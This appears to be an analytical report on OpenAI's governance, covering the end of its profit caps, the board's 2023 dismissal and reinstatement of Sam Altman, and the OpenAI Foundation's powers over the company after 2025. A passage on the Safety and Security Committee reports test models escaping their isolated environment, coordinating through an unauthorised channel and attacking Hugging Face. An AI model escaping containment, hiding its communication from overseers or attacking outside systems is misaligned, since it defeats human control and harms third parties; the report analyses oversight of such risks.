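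In April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles* (2026), but did not repeat the promise to stop and assist a rival. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That allows for a joint pause, but does not commit OpenAI to give way to anyone. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported the omission as the end of the pledge. But Altman's text does not mention or repeal the OpenAI Charter, and could not by itself release OpenAI from its agreement with California. OpenAI's board may still choose to stop and assist a rival, but outsiders are unlikely to be able to make it do so.

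### Why OpenAI abolished the caps

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove the caps, and removed them when it completed its restructuring that October. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". His argument addresses only part of the original case for the caps. Competition makes it less likely that one company's investors will capture most of the value of AGI, but it also makes a dangerous race more likely.

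The more immediate reason was the need to raise money. OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them ordinary, easily understood shares. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that investors had insisted on terms letting them drop some funding commitments, or reclaim their money with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. According to The Information, OpenAI argued that the new plan would satisfy a commitment to two of its investors, Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Removing the caps also made a stock market listing possible again.

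The open letter's signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, wanted the caps to stay. They asked what had changed since 2023, when Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and listed this among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, another signatory, the economist Luigi Zingales, had argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money.

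Zingales's argument works for a cap of 100 times the investment, but the investors OpenAI needed in 2024 and 2025 may have faced far lower caps. A single-digit cap could well deter an investor who hoped OpenAI would be worth several trillion dollars. OpenAI's own evidence is also limited, because its letter does not separate the effect of the caps from the effects of nonprofit control or unfamiliar shares. Investors clearly demanded a simpler structure, but it is less clear that they would have refused every structure with a cap.

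The investors had no votes, so they obtained the change by attaching conditions to money that OpenAI badly wanted. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to refuse but agreed. *Obsolete* reports that SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the restructuring was settled.

### What the nonprofit received instead

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in the PBC in place of its right to profits above the caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Obsolete cites a report that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

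Whether this exchange was fair depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps added up to about $272 billion. By that estimate, if OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the old terms and would get $78 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the old terms and would get $260 billion now. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a total payout of about $370 billion. These comparisons leave out the warrant, later dilution and the nonprofit's own capped stake.

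Levine's figure may well be too low, because OpenAI kept raising money and the caps were due to rise. If they had reached $1 trillion in total, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI were worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The new stake is safer, since the Foundation is no longer last in line to be paid, and it can sell shares to fund its work sooner. But the Foundation gave up most of the gains from extreme success, the outcome the caps were designed for, and the warrant returns an unknown part of them. In calling this "theft", Mowshowitz assumes that such success was likely enough to outweigh the other outcomes. OpenAI's founders had assumed much the same in 2019, when they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe investors and employees.

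Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. It describes the condition as a tenfold price rise within 15 years, which would reward haste more than a test of the price after 15 years. The ordinary shares also reward racing. In the earlier example, investors without a cap get 100 from racing and 12 from restraint, so a 26% holder gets 26 from racing and about 3 from restraint. The Foundation and the investors now both have a financial reason to race, so any restraint has to come from the Foundation's legal duties and its powers over the company's directors and safety decisions.

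## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting any investor on November 17, 2023, two years before OpenAI abolished its profit caps. Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but within five days they had reinstated him and most of them were leaving. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. The case went to trial in 2026, and several of the people involved testified under oath.

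### What the board was entitled to do

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The directors chose their own successors, and the nonprofit had no stockholders who could remove them. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the for-profit company but had no seat on the board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", according to GeekWire.

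Microsoft had a consent right over some OpenAI decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, certain "Major Decisions" needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire does not list the choice of chief executive among them.

Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary decision for a board, and the votes of four of OpenAI's six directors were enough to remove Altman. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

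In his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. The board already had legal power over its chief executive, but that power was of little use while his allies held most of the seats.

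The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and he later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or taken input from investors or customers, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026). If anyone with standing had challenged the dismissal in court, this limited preparation would have been their best evidence that the board had been careless.

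### From dismissal to return

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and a few others. Nadella told the jury that the handling of the dismissal was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

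By Saturday evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. On Monday he called for changes to OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

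More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the case against Altman. Both signed the letter, Murati first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

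On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text message. A later, less redacted version of the exhibit shows that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud (GeekWire). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let the economist Larry Summers decide Altman's future. Altman accepted Summers anyway and asked whether Microsoft could accept that.

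GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That description fits Greene, who did not join the board, better than Summers, who did. The texts are an incomplete record, because Musk's side selected them to support his case. They still show that Microsoft, an investor with no vote, screened candidates for the nonprofit's board at the invitation of the chief executive those candidates would supervise.

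OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, with a new board of D'Angelo, Summers and Bret Taylor, a technology executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Plans to enlarge the new board reportedly included no seats for Microsoft or other investors (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). Microsoft got the outcome it wanted without gaining any formal power over the board.

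### Why the directors gave way

Removing Altman and Brockman left four directors on the board. When Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could still outvote him, and nobody could dismiss them. They could have kept Shear in charge indefinitely, but he might have had almost no staff.

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her position had a legal basis, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purpose, and that purpose does not always require the business to survive. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough. He told the jury that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the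 instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the vote "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). A board can resist such a threat only if its members are willing to lose the company, and not all of these directors thought the dispute was worth losing OpenAI.

The employees had no legal right to choose their chief executive, but they could resign. Because OpenAI could not quickly replace them, their joint threat to leave worked as an informal veto. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the chapter on AI companies in the Harvard Law Review survey, calls workers with a large stake in future profits "superstakeholders". OpenAI had shielded its board from investors' votes but had given its employees a financial interest in growth similar to that of investors.

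The employees' financial interest was unusually pressing in November 2023. News organisations reported at the time that investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the unfinished sale in doubt. The employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their work, and the 700 signatures on their letter don't show how much each motive mattered.

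Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees weakened the board by making the employees' threat to resign more credible. They could leave together without giving up their pay or their project. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He mainly wanted to stop them from joining or founding a competitor.

Microsoft could also have put pressure on the board by withholding computing power. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explained that most of Microsoft's investment was in computing credits. The money it had not yet paid in was therefore largely computing it had not yet supplied. Its contracts guaranteed OpenAI supercomputers of certain sizes, but the analysts believed that Microsoft had planned to deliver far more than this. It could have withheld the excess without breaking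 any promise. The analysts also thought it might be able to claw back some of what it had already delivered, though that would have been more contentious.

No public evidence has emerged that Microsoft threatened either step. On November 19 Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership, according to *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). That week he also said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, testified that she took this to mean complete control and found it "terrifying", according to The Verge's *Zilis said that the fallout from Altman’s 2023 ouster changed her view* (2026). Nadella testified that he was trying to reassure customers and that "below" referred to computing. On either reading, the board would have needed another source of computing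 power to defy Microsoft, and it had not arranged one before dismissing Altman.

The directors might have done better with more preparation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, a commentary on Sutskever's deposition, blames the defeat on the board's refusal to explain itself and on Murati's failure to support a decision she had helped set in motion. Toner made a similar complaint about Murati in her own deposition: "she didn’t realize that she was the wind" (quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). Murati maintains that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring Altman back.

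Mowshowitz believes the dismissal would have stood if the board had explained it candidly from the start. A candid explanation would probably have won over some employees, since Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. But the share sale would have remained pending, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs.

### Whether investors could have sued

On November 20, news outlets reported that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board, but no investor sued. They would have had a weak case. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general may sue to enforce the directors' duties. The investors had put their money into the for-profit company, whose operating agreement placed the mission ahead of profit.

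Investors could have argued that the nonprofit had managed the company in bad faith towards them. Under Delaware law, an operating agreement cannot exclude the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. But courts apply that duty narrowly, and a board can act hastily without acting dishonestly. Altman's quick return also left investors with little lasting loss to recover.

A legal threat can still influence directors who doubt they would win or dread a legal fight. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*, reports Toner's complaint that a company lawyer used an "intimidation" tactic to pressure her. That pressure came from within OpenAI, not from an investor.

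### A breakdown in trust, or a safety dispute?

As part of the settlement, the new board investigated the dismissal. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Altman had discussed both men with Microsoft before they joined the board, which is a reason for caution about their inquiry into his conduct. However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

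Most of the sworn evidence supports the review's account of the immediate cause. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Field and Lopatto, summarising the testimony, report that the main ground was Altman's lack of candour about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Altman, also concludes that the dispute was mostly about ordinary business matters.

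The former directors maintain that trust and safety were connected issues. McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it had meaningful oversight of the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI.

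Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

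The directors' argument is sound, because a part-time board cannot judge whether a model is safe if it cannot rely on what the chief executive reports. But they did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular system, so the dismissal is only indirect evidence about test decision A, holding back one's own AI. Employees might have accepted a pause more readily than the dismissal if the board had justified it with evidence of a specific danger. They might also have resisted it more, since a long pause would have threatened the value of their shares whoever was in charge.

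If the directors hoped to make OpenAI more cautious, the result disappointed them. Fried and Reiter count the episode as another case of double trouble. Sutskever left in May 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment Team, which researched how to control very powerful AI. Later that year, OpenAI told a second group, which studied the risks of AGI, that the group would be dissolved too. These closures followed the board's defeat, but the defeat may not have caused them.

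### The approach to Anthropic

During the same weekend, the directors briefly considered test decision B, merging with a rival. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* reported on November 20, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and possibly combining the companies, and that he had declined both.

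Sutskever gave a different account in his deposition. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had made the first contact. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were. He opposed the idea but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly.

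Toner publicly called this account false, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. She denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors favoured a merger. In testimony played at the trial, she said the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", though it is unclear which of the two ideas she meant. The witnesses agree that the conversation took place and led to nothing, but disagree about who wanted it.

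The board could have opened talks with Anthropic and appointed Amodei to run OpenAI without anyone's permission, which would have put a competitor's leader in charge without a formal merger. Merging the for-profit company would have been much harder, because the 2019 memo gave Microsoft an effective veto. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights also covered the 2025 restructuring, so they were very probably in force in 2023. Nadella regarded losing OpenAI's staff to competitors as the worst outcome, so it is hard to imagine him consenting. Anthropic's board would also have had to approve the merger.

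Even with every approval, the directors could not have forced the people who made OpenAI valuable to join Anthropic. A merger agreement could have transferred contracts, computers and trained models, but most of the staff were threatening to leave over a change of chief executive, and they might have objected at least as strongly to working for a rival.

The OpenAI Charter's other route, to stop competing and assist the rival, might have avoided the veto on mergers, but not the loss of staff. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and had a subsidiary ready to employ the people who built it. Nadella told the jury that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear". If the board had stopped OpenAI from competing that weekend, much of its work could have resumed at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority.

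## The OpenAI Foundation's powers over OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, ending its profit caps. The nonprofit no longer manages the business directly. A new public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, runs it under its own board. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls that board through special shares and has a separate say over safety. The Foundation's powers come from the company's certificate of incorporation, its contracts with the company, and the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for not opposing the restructuring.

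OpenAI's 30-page certificate of incorporation authorises about 23.4 billion shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The Foundation's control depends on the Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) quotes or summarises the main terms.

### Electing and removing directors

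As long as it holds the Class N stock, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but "the power and authority", without "sole", to remove them. Some accounts miss this distinction. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* applies "sole" to both powers. OpenAI writes that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is true but leaves open whether anyone else can remove them.

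The Foundation can remove OpenAI's directors, and so can the stockholders by a two-thirds vote. For the stockholders' power, Not For Private Gain, the campaign that opposed the restructuring, cites Article V, paragraph 3 of the certificate of incorporation. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Delaware's default rule would have let only the Foundation, as holder of the Class N stock, remove these directors without cause. The campaign mentions no requirement of cause, and it seems to assume there is none, because it fears that investors will dismiss directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

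Investors would struggle to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote, a removal the Foundation opposes would need the support of about 90% of all the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft. The required share falls as the company issues new stock and dilutes the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 20%, a removal would need about 83% of the other shares.

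The company now has nine directors, so investors could vote out three in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Even a successful vote would therefore not give investors a friendlier board. The threat of removal might make a director hesitate to support a costly pause, but removing directors would not itself end the pause.

### Consent over mergers, voting stock and the charter

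The Class N stock also carries consent rights. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines, or the article of its certificate that states its mission;
- agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in start-up charters usually means a merger or sale that transfers control, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
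- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The exception allows the company to authorise more Class B common stock, or to issue it in an acquisition, without asking the Foundation. The wording implies that Class B holders could vote for directors in some circumstances, perhaps if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock. In the meantime, a large acquisition paid for in Class B shares could dilute the Foundation's 26% stake.

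The Foundation can therefore block test decision B, merging with a rival, but it cannot use these rights to order a merger. The rights also do not cover decisions to hold back a model, buy a competitor, or help a rival in a way that falls short of a sale of material assets. The Foundation can still influence those decisions by replacing the directors who make them.

### When directors may consider only the mission

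OpenAI's certificate removes the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

This rule changes what investors can argue in court. An investor who sues over a withheld model cannot argue that the directors neglected profit, because the certificate forbade them to consider it. The investor would have to show that safety was not the real issue. A stockholder who believes that the board released a dangerous model to make money could claim that it violated the certificate. That claim might not require the 2% stake needed for a claim about balancing.

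The rule's scope is debatable because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a second assessment that September. Decision A, holding back one's own AI, fits the rule most easily, if the board acts because it considers the AI dangerous. If the board stopped a project to save money, the ordinary balancing duty would apply.

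Decision B is harder to classify. Directors could reasonably treat the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it as a safety issue about OpenAI's own conduct. But the rule only limits what directors may consider. A merger still needs a stockholder vote, and stockholders are free to vote for their own profit.

The rule probably does not cover most forms of decision C, lawful pressure on rivals. A competitor's dangerous model is not obviously an issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in 2025 for not explicitly covering lobbying. Refusing to supply a competitor with a model that is good at hacking would be easier to defend as a safety decision, because it concerns OpenAI's own product. The board may still campaign for binding limits on the whole industry, but it must then also consider the cost to investors.

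The mission is also open to interpretation. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years and found that the current one does not mention safety. It quotes the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who expects the omission to make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The rule stops a director from defending a risky release because it will make money, but the director can still argue that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner.

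### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee at first only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. Its current powers date from a written decision of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

The California Attorney General's memorandum makes the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the Foundation, not of the company. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

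The committee has more power over decision A than anyone else outside the company's management and board, and investors have no vote on how it uses that power. But the memorandum refers specifically to halting a release. The unpublished contract may determine whether the committee could also stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI.

That uncertainty became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the findings, roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

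A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The mission-only rule binds directors, but employees made the immediate decisions. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

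The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said it had met no resistance. The reasons and dates are not public, so the delays may have come before the restructuring. The company's cooperation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the company would respond if the committee blocked a major product for months, because a short delay costs investors little.

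In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing as a new model, Astra, approached Critical, the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached Critical and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra within days. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026), the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably allowed this one. The pause shows that decision A is possible on a small scale, but there is no public evidence that the committee ordered the pause.

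### What the attorneys general can learn and enforce

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a new mission, an amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that omits material facts does not count. California may hire experts to review the proposed change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. Delaware will also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

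Notice gives the attorneys general time to act, but not a veto. To stop a transaction, they would have to persuade a court that it broke OpenAI's commitments or the Foundation directors' duties to the mission and the public. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". If OpenAI withheld material facts, California could also reopen its decision not to object, because it made that decision conditional on complete information and reserved all its rights.

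The 21-day rule does not cover pausing a training run, withholding a model or contracting to help a rival without changing control of the company. The board can therefore act on decision A before any state official knows, and officials may learn of a dangerous release only afterwards. Officials get regular information through meetings, for which the company's senior managers must be available every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also notify California before materially changing the safety committee's authority.

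Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. The legal basis is sound, because state attorneys general supervise charities. But they would have difficulty proving a commercial motive, because the directors could say they believed the release would benefit humanity. They would also struggle to force OpenAI to stop developing a model that its directors honestly considered safe.

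Their oversight is narrower than it was when the nonprofit managed the whole business, but it may be more active, because OpenAI now has to keep specific promises and attend meetings. California is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreement. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, acting under consumer protection law, also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private lawsuits over the restructuring are a separate way to constrain the company.

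### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation has eleven directors. Nine also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. As chair of the safety committee, Kolter is entitled to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the information that its directors regularly get.

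OpenAI explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap has practical advantages, since directors who sit on both boards know the business and can act quickly. But it weakens the Foundation's strongest power, the power to replace the company's directors, because most of the people voting would be those same directors. Assuming a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine votes.

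The agreements with the attorneys general require directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The training can clarify how those duties differ, but the directors still have loyalties to both organizations.

California's agreement also called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year. OpenAI originally said that one of its existing directors would leave the company's board, but it added new directors instead. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment satisfies Delaware's version, which requires only that two Foundation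 directors stay off the company's board. It does not satisfy a strict reading of California's version, because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement, but the *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met.

Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021, might well support a pause. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wants developers to slow down "as necessary". He also sits on the safety committee, where his expertise may give him more influence than his single vote does on the full board. He advises a US government body that tests AI models, but the OpenAI Foundation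 says that in that role he will take no part in any model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI.

Dismissing the chief executive is harder than in 2023, when four votes out of six were enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which draws on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so dismissing him would take the votes of six of the other eight directors, and three could block it. A majority of the Foundation's board could remove that block by replacing the three directors, but those three and Altman also sit on the Foundation's board.

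Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The critics' report card cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before any stock market listing.

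Several directors could therefore lose money or an important product if OpenAI withheld its models, which may make them less willing to choose decision A. None of this proves that a director has voted improperly.

### The critics' assessments and OpenAI's answers

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no control over the business. It still judged the new structure weaker than the old one, and listed five signs of whether OpenAI was taking the arrangement seriously.

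| What the campaign looked for in November 2025 | What was public by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who keep their two roles separate | Nothing on how they do so |
| A new, independent Foundation director with relevant expertise | Christiano's appointment in September 2026 |
| An independent and qualified chief executive for the Foundation | No appointment by September |
| Staff and experts for the safety committee | No evidence of dedicated staff |
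| More disclosure about the committee and the promise to assist a rival | The OpenAI Charter still online, but no plan for carrying out the promise |

Not For Private Gain's second assessment, written shortly before Christiano's appointment, warned that the Foundation might not be overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended. Its best evidence is that the Foundation had hired people to award grants but, as far as the public record shows, nobody to supervise the company. The company must lend the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee may be borrowing company staff without announcing it, but then it would depend on the people it is supposed to check.

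The campaign also objected to Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit, in which he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The remark is consistent with the campaign's view of where the Foundation has put its effort, but it doesn't prove that Taylor ignores the Foundation's oversight role, because he was answering a question about research staff.

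The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and the report card repeats the claim. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The OpenAI Foundation presented Christiano's appointment as part of its answer on governance, describing him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It also credited the attorneys general with strengthening the structure. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Better evidence from outsiders could help the committee, but the committee would still decide whether to halt a release.

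The committee also needs employees willing to report problems. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is their side of a disputed event, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the committee may hear about dangers too late to use its powers.

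The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not done so by September 2026, and seems not to have done so by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. Without one, the public has little besides Kolter's testimony to show how the committee works.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI is considering a listing in 2027, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments of Vélez and Vince with that plan. The Foundation's legal rights had not changed by September 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring, and saw no sign that it had acted without the Foundation's consent where consent was required.

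Companies usually rewrite their charters before they go public. The Foundation could refuse any change that disproportionately harmed its Class N rights, and would have to notify California before accepting a material reduction in them, so new investors could not remove these powers on their own. But they could make their investment conditional on the Foundation giving up some of these powers, as earlier investors made theirs conditional on removing the profit caps. The Foundation's directors would again have to decide whether to agree.

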